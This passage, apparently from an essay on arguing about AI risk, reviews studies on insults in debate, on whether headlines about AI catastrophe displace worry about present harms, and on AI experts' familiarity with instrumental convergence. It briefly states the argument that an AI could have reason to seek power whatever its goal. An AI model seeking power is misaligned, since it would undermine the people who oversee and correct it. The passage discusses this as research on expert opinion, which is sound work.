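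The nanotechnology result also might not apply to AI. Most participants knew little about nanoparticles, so strangers' comments may have affected them more than comments about AI would affect someone who uses it every day. The insults also came from anonymous commenters, and when a Nobel laureate or chief executive is rude, readers may react to his reputation as much as his tone. A useful test would give people the same argument about AI from the same named expert, with and without an insult, then measure what they believe and how well they understood the argument.

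### How people react to warnings about AI

Critics of extinction warnings often say that such warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased people's worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

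This is good evidence against the claim that the warnings crowd out readers' other worries, at least right after reading. We can infer little from it about politicians and charities, who have limited time and money and may have to choose among these concerns. The experiments also used ordinary headlines, so they do not test whether mocking the warnings or the people who doubt them changes what anyone believes.

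Another 2025 study is relevant to the rule about answering an opponent's best argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI could have a reason to seek power whatever its goal. The experts who were least worried about AI also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Understanding the argument might make them worry more, or the worry might come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The sample was small and not random. Still, the many experts who had not heard of instrumental convergence could not have passed Caplan's test on it.
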